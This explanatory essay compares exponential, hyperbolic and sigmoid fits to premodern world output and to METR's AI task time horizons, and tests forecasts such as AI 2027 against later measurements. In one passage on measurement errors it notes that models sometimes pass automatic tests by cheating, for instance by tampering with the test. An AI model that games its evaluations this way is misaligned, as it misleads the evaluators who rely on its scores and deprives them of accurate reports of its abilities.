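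To tell the two accounts apart, we have to look for acceleration within the premodern period. Output before 1800 depended mostly on population, so population estimates can stand in for it. McEvedy and Jones, whose 1978 atlas is the usual source, put the world's population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE and about 600 million in 1700. Published estimates for the time of Christ range from about 170 million to 400 million. The table shows how the result changes with the estimate used for that date.

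| Population in 1 CE | Yearly growth, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Yearly growth, 1 CE to 1700 | Implied B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 0.037% | 0.074% | 0.27 |
| 250 million | 0.041% | 0.052% | 0.09 |
| 400 million | 0.046% | 0.024% | −0.26 |

Growth doubled from one period to the next under the lowest estimate and halved under the highest. Comparing two long averages is a crude test, but more detailed tests depend on equally uncertain numbers. Garfinkel has the stronger case on this point, because the premodern data can't show that growth was accelerating, though they don't show that it was steady either.

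Even if history moved in steps, output could still reach infinity at a finite date (a singularity) if each new growth mode arrived sooner and grew faster than the last. But this would require an endless series of further steps, and we have seen only two or three.

### How researchers estimate ancient output

Nobody measured world output before modern times, so Roodman calculates it by multiplying population by income per person. For 10,000 BCE he assumes a subsistence income of $400 a year, which for 4 million people gives an output of $1.6 billion. From year 1 onwards he relies on the economic historian Angus Maddison, who estimated incomes of $467 for year 1, $453 for 1000 and $566 for 1500. Between these dates, Roodman assumes income rises and falls with population. This makes income fall between 1300 and 1400, though historians think the survivors of the Black Death in Europe became richer.

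Income per person hardly changes for thousands of years in this series, so early output is almost proportional to population. For that period, a curve that fits both series therefore has little more evidence behind it than a curve that fits one.

De Long's series, which Hanson used, depends on population even more. De Long noticed that between the early 19th century and about the Second World War, each percentage point of population growth went with $1,165 more income per person. He used this relation to infer incomes back to a million years ago. If population growth rises from 0.1% to 0.5% a year, the rule adds $466 to income per person, which is more than the subsistence level. So whenever population growth accelerates in his series, output automatically accelerates even more. Maddison's later estimates didn't support the rule. They show income falling slightly between years 1 and 1000,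 when the rule has it rising.

The population figures have problems too. McEvedy and Jones wrote that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World for the Past Two Thousand Years* (2023), the economic historian Timothy Guinnane argues that many of their estimates are little more than guesses and that statistical results based on them are unreliable. He also points out that McEvedy and Jones often inferred a population's size from how well they thought its economy was doing. If researchers then use these numbers to show that population and the economy grew together, they partly recover that assumption.

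Compilers' assumptions can also determine the shape of the curve. A compiler who believes that ancient growth was slow and smooth will fill a 5,000-year gap with a slow, smooth curve, hiding any jumps or collapses. Later compilers copy and adjust the earlier numbers. Roodman acknowledges that the published series are not independent, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate.

A single population estimate can change the growth trend inferred for the Stone Age. Hanson took an estimate of half a million people for about 750,000 BCE from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman multiplied the paper's figures for land area and population density and got 9.65 million, and Weiss agreed that there was probably an error. If 9.65 million were right, the population would have been larger then than in 10,000 BCE, and the steady growth of Hanson's hunting mode would disappear.

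Roodman tested the effect of errors by raising or lowering all the figures together, with the largest changes in the earliest ones. The median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. This suggests that a bias shared by all the estimates would have little effect on the median. But the test doesn't cover errors that differ from one date to the next, such as a wrong figure for year 1 alone, which can make premodern growth appear to speed up or slow down.

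### The slowdown after 1960

Data for recent decades are much better, and they don't follow the hyperbola. By Maddison's estimates, world output grew by 4.9% a year between 1950 and 1973 and by 3.0% a year between 1973 and 1998. *The Insecure Future of the World Economic Growth* (2015) puts growth at 2.7% in 2014 and finds it settling towards a constant rate, which would make output grow exponentially. Growth in 2025 was again 2.7%, according to NL4WorldBank's *Global economic resilience masks an uneven growth outlook*, which forecasts about the same rate through 2027. Roodman's hyperbola implies growth of about 8% in 2025. Different ways of converting currencies explain only a small part of this gap.

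The break may have come earlier than 1960. *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research* (2017) finds that output followed a hyperbola until the early 1900s and has followed a slower path since. In the United States, output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, with no lasting acceleration.

One explanation is that world output went through one large jump rather than following a hyperbola. The jump spread from country to country over two centuries, and growth slowed as the poorer countries caught up. Fast growth between 1950 and 1973 would then be partly due to recovery from the war and catch-up in Europe and Japan.

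The other explanation is that the hyperbola described a real feedback loop that later stopped. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that for most of the last 10,000 years more output led to more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. As countries became rich, families had fewer children, and extra output stopped producing extra people. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that the most plausible models, in which ideas become harder to find, need a growing population just to keep growth constant. Under these models, it is unsurprising that growth has not risen since 1880.

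The broken loop explains the long-run change better than it explains the slowdown. Between Maddison's two periods, population growth fell only from 1.9% to 1.7% a year, while growth in income per person fell from 2.9% to 1.3%. Fewer births can't directly account for most of the slowdown. They could have reduced the number of new researchers, but only decades later.

### What automated research would have to achieve

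If the loop broke because more output no longer led to more people, machines that do people's work could restore it. More output would pay for more computers, which would do more research and raise output further. Davidson argues from this that explosive growth, which he defines as more than 30% a year, is a serious possibility by 2100.

Roodman's paper contains a condition that shows what this would take. Suppose spending on research improves technology, but an exponent φ describes how existing technology affects the next advance. A negative φ means that ideas get harder to find. Roodman adapted a study of American research from 1930 to 2015 and got a φ of about −3. At that value, once technology has doubled, it takes 16 times as much research spending to keep it improving at the same percentage rate. If φ is below 1, growth can be explosive when

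(combined weight of the inputs that grow with output) + 1/(1 − φ) > 1.

An input's weight is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. In Roodman's example, labour, capital and skills each have a weight of 0.3, and fixed natural resources have the remaining 0.1. With φ = −3, the second term is 0.25.

| Inputs that grow with output | Combined weight | Total | Explosive? |
|---|---|---|---|
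| Labour, capital and skills | 0.90 | 1.15 | yes |
| Capital and skills only | 0.60 | 0.85 | no |
| Capital, skills and machines with half of labour's weight | 0.75 | 1.00 | borderline |

The same economy grows explosively while population responds to output, but not once that response stops. If machines then replace labour completely, the total goes back to 1.15. If they take over less than half of labour's weight, growth doesn't explode. Roodman chose these weights for illustration, so the exact threshold means little, but the example shows how much depends on small differences. The main objection in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* is that, in such models, returns slightly below the threshold lead to ordinary growth and returns slightly above it lead to infinite output.

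A fit to 12,000 years of output can't supply these numbers. The forecaster needs evidence that machines can do nearly all the tasks in research and production, since the remaining human tasks could hold back everything else. The forecaster also needs evidence that ideas won't get harder to find too quickly, that owners will keep investing output in more machines, and that energy and materials won't run out. When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity uses up, his simulated economy began to explode and then collapsed.

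Delays also rule out a singularity. Suppose today's growth depends on output D years ago, because companies need time to build machines and put ideas to use. For the next D years, growth depends only on past output, which is finite, so output stays finite. The same reasoning applies to every later period of D years. Roodman also notes that innovations take time to adopt and that such lags prevent infinite output. Growth could still become extremely fast, so an economic explosion remains possible.

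### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that computers were already replacing other inputs in this way. If machines can easily substitute for workers, companies should use much more computing as it gets cheaper. Capital's share of national income should then grow and labour's should shrink. Productivity and the amount of capital per unit of output should both rise ever faster. Consumers should also spend a growing share of their money on information goods as those goods get cheaper.

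Nordhaus compared these predictions mainly with American data. A few indicators, including capital's share of income, had moved in the predicted direction, but most had not, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. His data end before the recent advances in AI, so the conclusion applies to the economy of the 2010s. The tests are still useful because anyone can repeat them with new data, and because shares of income and investment could change before total growth does.

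Total growth might give very little warning of a jump to a new growth mode. In Hanson's example, where the economy in the new mode doubles every 2.3 weeks, the growth rate rises by only 6% of its previous value in the first noticeable year, for instance from 3% to 3.2%. Within six years, the economy grows by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. World growth of 2.7% in 2025 is therefore weak evidence against a future jump. It is much stronger evidence against Roodman's hyperbola, which implies that growth should already have been about three times as fast.

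## What do exponential and hyperbolic fits to AI progress show?

The record of AI progress is much shorter than that of world output. METR's time horizons start in 2019 with OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model that could manage tasks of a few seconds at most. By early 2026, the best models had horizons of many hours. Researchers have fitted exponentials, S-curves and hyperbolas to the horizons of the 15 or so models that set records, and the curves give very different forecasts.

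### From task results to a time horizon

METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to attempt software and research tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. A task's length is the geometric mean of these times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If nobody succeeded at a task, or nobody tried it, a researcher estimates its length. Each AI model attempts each task, usually eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

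For each model, METR fits a curve for the probability p of completing a task of length t:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The constant β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon equals h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file, including a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. These horizons imply a β of 0.59. The fitted curve predicts success on 81% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the 30% figure extrapolates the curve beyond the data.

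To get a doubling time, METR takes the models that were at the frontier when they came out, plots the logarithms of their horizons against their release dates, and fits a straight line by least squares. In this fit, METR treats each horizon as exact, although the estimates have wide error ranges.

Thomas Kwa of METR explains in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) that a model with a 12-hour horizon can replace 12 hours of human labour with a 50% success rate, though it usually finishes much faster than a person would. A horizon also applies only to tasks like those used to measure it. Horizons for mathematics are close to those for software, but those for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter.

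### One set of models, three doubling times

In January 2026, METR (2026) published Time Horizon 1.1, a new set of estimates based on more tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had the longest horizon, at 320 minutes. The table shows METR's doubling times for three time windows, and when the longest horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) if it kept growing from 320 minutes at each rate.

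| Data used | Doubling time | Growth per year | 167 hours reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

Reaching 167 hours takes almost exactly five doublings, so the choice of window moves the date by 17 months. The shorter windows reflect recent progress better but contain fewer models. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time in the data since 2023, but no interval for the data since 2024.

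The choice of tasks also affects the slope. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones. The new tasks made the line steeper because they lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR attributes the change to a slightly different mix of difficulty, which arose because it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks.

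In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20%. A 20% lower starting value would delay the dates in the table by about a third of a doubling time, or one to two months. Starting instead from the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6, the latest model, gives February 2028, June 2027 and January 2027. This moves the slowest forecast about five months earlier, but the choice of window still affects the dates more than the starting point does.

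Later growth was faster than the trend since 2019 had implied. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a response to the January update, estimates growth at about tenfold a year (doubling every 110 days), up from about threefold before 2024. It forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers) takes up a large share of computing budgets.

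### A sigmoid that levelled off too early

Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid (logistic) curve to METR's older estimates. The latest model they included was OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released on 19 November 2025. The fitted curve passed its inflection point on 6 June 2025, which suggested that progress was already heading toward a plateau.

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. In METR's older estimates, o3, the frontier model just before the inflection date, had a time horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4, the one just after, had a horizon of 109 minutes. The ceiling should therefore be about 200 minutes.

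The single sigmoid failed within months. Opus 4.5, released five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the older tasks, but its 95% interval started at 110 minutes, so this result alone could not rule out the curve. Opus 4.6 provides a stronger test because its interval runs from 5.3 to about 61 hours. That is above the sigmoid's ceiling even if we raise the ceiling by 55%, as much as the new tasks raised GPT-5's estimate, to about 5.2 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* then put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May 2026.

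The sigmoid had fitted the earlier data very well. Its typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 for METR's exponential (mean squared errors of 27 and 340 square minutes). But the sigmoid was fitted to minimise errors in minutes, which depend mostly on the longest horizons, whereas METR's exponential was fitted to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

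They also proposed a model in which a system's capability is the product of two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for training it to reason step by step. The first sigmoid had its inflection in November 2024, and the second was predicted to have its inflection in June 2026. The product stays close to METR's seven-month exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, so the failure of the single sigmoid doesn't refute it. However, both the product and the exponential gave too short a time horizon for Opus 4.6. Doubling every seven months from Opus 4.5 gives only about six and a half hours by February 2026.

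The growth rate of such a product falls each time a component levels off, and only a new component can raise it again. Ge and colleagues therefore think the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will arrive. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible, and offer their curves as an alternative rather than a forecast.

### Hyperbolas with unstable dates

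METR's 2025 paper found that an exponential, with an R-squared of 0.98, fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A later post on the forum LessWrong fitted a hyperbola to METR's horizons and got a singularity in the near future, but someone who replied found an error and preferred the exponential. *Think Fast* (June 2026) got an R-squared of 0.87 for an exponential and 0.82 for a hyperbola, whose singularity date jumped when the fit was repeated on resampled data.

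The formula h = K/(t* − t)^k has three constants, so three models are enough to determine it and to show why the singularity date is so unstable. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes in February 2025. For the third model, Opus 4.5 in November 2025, METR's 95% interval runs from 170 to 729 minutes. The table shows how the singularity date depends on Opus 4.5's true horizon.

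| Horizon of Opus 4.5 | Singularity date |
|---|---|
| 170 minutes | none, because growth would have slowed |
| 240 minutes | April 2030 |
| 320 minutes (METR's estimate) | December 2027 |
| 400 minutes | April 2027 |
| 729 minutes | July 2026 |

A 25% error in one horizon moves the date by eight months in one direction or more than two years in the other. Including more AI models in the fit would reduce the instability, but the date would still depend on how much the doubling time has shrunk, and a few recent, very uncertain horizons determine that.

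The plain hyperbola, with k fixed at 1, does much worse. One fitted through GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 would have become infinite in early December 2025, less than two weeks after Opus 4.5 came out.

### The superexponential option in AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superhuman within a few years. METR's data were important to the group's forecasts. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the group later called the time-horizon benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

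One of its forecasting models estimated when AI would be able to do the work of the best programmers at an AI company. It calculated when the time horizon would reach the length this requires. In some simulations the doubling time stayed constant, but in others each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes a time D, all the doublings together take

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = 10D,

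so the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the initial doubling time.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal criticised this model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025). Titotal's objections included that the superexponential curve was presented with too little evidence and that it made the forecast almost independent of how capable current AI systems were.

This second objection follows from the formula. Suppose the target is a 2,000-hour task, about a year of work, and the current horizon is 320 minutes. With a constant doubling time, reaching the target takes 8.6D. If the current horizon were a thousand times shorter, it would take 18.5D. On the superexponential curve, the two times are 5.9D and 8.6D. The extra ten doublings come at the end, when each takes very little time, so a current horizon a thousand times shorter delays the forecast date by less than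 three initial doubling times.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, agreed with some of the criticisms and made corrections, but he still considered superexponential growth a serious possibility. In a later version of the model, a parameter sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. Kwa wrote in January 2026 that changing this parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on its value.

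The next table shows how the assumption affects near and distant targets. It starts from 320 minutes in November 2025 with a first doubling time of 130.8 days.

| Each doubling takes | One month of work (167 hours) | Ten years of work (20,000 hours) | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% less time than the last | February 2027 | July 2027 | September 2027 |
| 10% less | May 2027 | June 2028 | June 2029 |
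| the same time | September 2027 | February 2030 | never |
| 10% more | January 2028 | June 2033 | never |

The curves' dates for month-long tasks are within a year of one another, while their dates for ten-year tasks span almost six years. Data on month-long tasks could rule out some of the curves only if METR could measure such long horizons to within a factor of about 2.

### Could a time horizon become infinite?

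Supporters of the superexponential curve also have an argument that doesn't depend on how well it fits the data. If an AI could do anything a person can do, including planning and noticing and correcting its own mistakes, its success rate might never fall below 50%, however long the task. Its 50% horizon would then be infinite by definition. Kwa considers this a good argument that growth will eventually become superexponential.

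Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, gives a more concrete reason in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). People can rarely split a one-hour task, such as fixing a bug, among several workers. A month-long project is easier to divide, and projects that take years of labour almost always consist of smaller pieces. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of any size, with some copies assigning work to others. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because dividing up a six-month project might itself be a two-month task.

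If she is even partly right, an infinite horizon would mean that hours of work by one person had stopped being a useful measure of difficulty, not that capability was infinite. One of her colleagues has proposed instead using the calendar time a large team would need, which would grow more slowly for tasks that are easy to divide.

A different mechanism would keep the horizon finite. Suppose a model has a constant chance e of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work. It then completes about half of the tasks that are 0.693/e hours long. A 1% chance per hour gives a horizon of 69 hours, and halving the chance doubles the horizon. If error rates fall exponentially, the horizon grows exponentially. It would become infinite only if the model could also recover from its mistakes, so that they stopped accumulating.

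Neither mechanism determines when a model would become general enough for the horizon to explode. That could take a few years or several decades, and growth before then could be exponential, faster or slower. The mechanisms make a superexponential curve reasonable to consider, but they don't support a particular rate, such as each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. That rate would have to be estimated from the data, and the hyperbola fits show that the data barely constrain it.

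### Errors in the horizon and errors in the trend

The longest tasks matter most for measuring new models, but METR has few of them. Of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 suite, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably, which leaves little room to measure a better model.

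In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry of METR tested how much Opus 4.6's horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes depended on choices in the analysis:

| Change | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 hours |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjust for random errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
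| Make the last two changes together | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Surprisingly, the first row shows that giving a model more successes lowers its horizon. This happens because the fitted curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten it, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a greater length. The drop on private tasks came almost entirely from leaving out a few public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

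The errors in task lengths are large. Barry found that 80% of single human attempts took a time within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of 4. The longest recorded lengths are likely to be overestimates, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated. Barry adjusts for this but stresses that the adjustment is very uncertain.

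A model can also pass an automatic test by cheating, for instance by tampering with the test. If METR counts a cheating attempt as a success, the measured horizon is too long, and if it counts the attempt as a failure, the horizon may be too short, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. METR changed or removed some tasks in January 2026 because they were easy to cheat on.

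Many of these problems affect the level of the horizons more than their growth. If every task were half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans through the whole analysis. Horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and including failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

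An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. Horizons rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in nine months, a doubling every 113 days. If METR had measured the first correctly but overestimated the second by a factor of 2, the doubling time would be 193 days, almost the same as the average since 2019, and the apparent acceleration in 2025 would disappear. Kwa reports that his colleague Tom Cunningham raised this possibility because most long tasks lack measured human times. ErnestScribbler also could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people for harder tasks. One of Barry's checks suggests that the error is not so large, since treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task lowers recent horizons by only 10% to 15%.

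Nguyen and Fithian examined whether equal steps on METR's chart represent equal progress. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the results of 26 models and compared it with the time the task takes humans. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

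Nguyen and Fithian also scored each model's ability without using human time as a unit. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons, with an R-squared of 0.996. So the models did improve at roughly the pace METR's chart shows, but converting their ability into hours is less reliable. Nobody knows how much harder tasks get as they lengthen beyond 30 hours, which matters for any forecast of when AI will do a month's work. If they hardly get harder, horizons could jump without much improvement in ability.

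### The same models on real research tasks

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI models' time horizons are far longer on benchmarks than in real work. He used internal data from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of research task that models complete 80% of the time. He got about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons inferred from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

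Some of this gap was expected. METR's human times come from skilled programmers who are new to a task, and an expert who already knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. Real tasks also tend to have vaguer goals and no automatic test.

Naam also argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than forecast. OpenAI's own figures are more mixed. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

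We can convert these rates into horizons by placing the tasks at the geometric mean of each range (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and using the same type of curve as METR.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew almost as fast as on METR's benchmark, while the 80% horizon, calculated from the same success rates, hardly grew. The agents improved a lot on long tasks, but the curve implies little improvement on short ones, because success fell less steeply with length in October than in March. Each month's curve is based on only two points and extends well below two hours, so the 80% figures are especially uncertain. The calculation still shows that people can disagree about whether progress is fast because they have chosen different success thresholds.

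METR's benchmark showed the same pattern for a while. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.4, but the 80% horizon grew only from about 49 to 70 minutes. The 80% horizon then rose to about four hours for Mythos Preview, according to Naam's chart.

The type of task also matters. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. METR's latest results also show uneven progress. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and ones that require judgement. Some capabilities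 were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### A step in 2024 or continuing acceleration?

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index doesn't depend on estimates of how long tasks take humans. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. A later Epoch analysis, with data to September 2026, gives about 14 points a year since September 2024, so growth sped up once and has been roughly steady since.

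Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 or 15 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. By this rule, if Epoch's index rises by a constant number of points per year, METR's horizon grows exponentially.

A single speed-up in 2024 could also explain why METR's doubling time is shorter when the fitted window starts later. A window that begins in 2019 averages the slow and fast periods, while one that begins in 2024 covers only the fast period. A smoothly accelerating curve would produce the same pattern. The two are also hard to distinguish in world output, where a few jumps can resemble a hyperbola. For publicly released models, Epoch's data favour a single speed-up, because progress did not keep accelerating in 2025 and 2026 as it would have on a hyperbola.

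Unreleased models show a different trend. METR examined internal data at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, though it considered this share very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

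This feedback could make growth superexponential, since better models would speed up the research that produces the next ones. But the evidence covers one company and one year, and METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't resolve this disagreement.

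### Forecasts that were too slow

METR's original trend underestimated the growth that followed. A doubling every seven months implies 2.4-fold growth in nine months, but Kwa wrote in January 2026 that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper.

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she went higher because recent growth might be faster. By 5 March, after Opus 4.6, she considered her forecast much too low. She guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours and that METR might be unable to measure it. METR considers values above 16 hours on the January suite unreliable, so it may never be clear how wrong the first forecast was or whether the second was better.

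Expert forecasts have moved in the same direction. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, review surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, and find that all of them now put artificial general intelligence earlier than before. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The new date can't be checked yet, and Sarma and colleagues note that the field has few resolved forecasts to test its methods against.

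The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). In 2026 it concluded that recent results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks, where forecasts can be checked quickly. The panel's median date for artificial general intelligence was still about 2050.

Some forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research were also too low. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic was close to 2 times, though the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing.

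### Forecasts that were too fast

In the original *AI 2027* scenario, by late 2026 models complete tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 they complete tasks that take more than a year. METR's last published horizon before its November update was at least 16 hours. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, later extrapolated from Anthropic's index and estimated a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models, which is still well short of a working month. Naam calculates that the scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100 on real research tasks.

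The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and found that the quantities it could measure had progressed about two thirds as fast as in its scenario. If that pace continues, actual progress will fall further behind the scenario each year, especially if the scenario assumes accelerating growth. But if horizons double every four months, a forecast of task length that is eight times too high is only a year early.

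Ge and colleagues' single sigmoid erred in the opposite direction and failed sooner. A forecaster who used it in November 2025 would have expected horizons to level off at just over three hours, but six months later METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours. Someone who extended the seven-month trend from Opus 4.5 would have forecast about ten hours for May 2026, which was also too low but much closer.

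*AI 2027* did better on research speed than on task length. thezvi judges that a twofold speed-up in October 2026 is several months ahead of the scenario. In the scenario, AI assistants already make algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026, although they are still bad at long tasks. Researchers at Anthropic likewise told METR, according to Infobae, that AI mainly assisted them and rarely worked fully autonomously. Research can therefore accelerate before task horizons reach months, which a forecast based only on METR's curve would miss.
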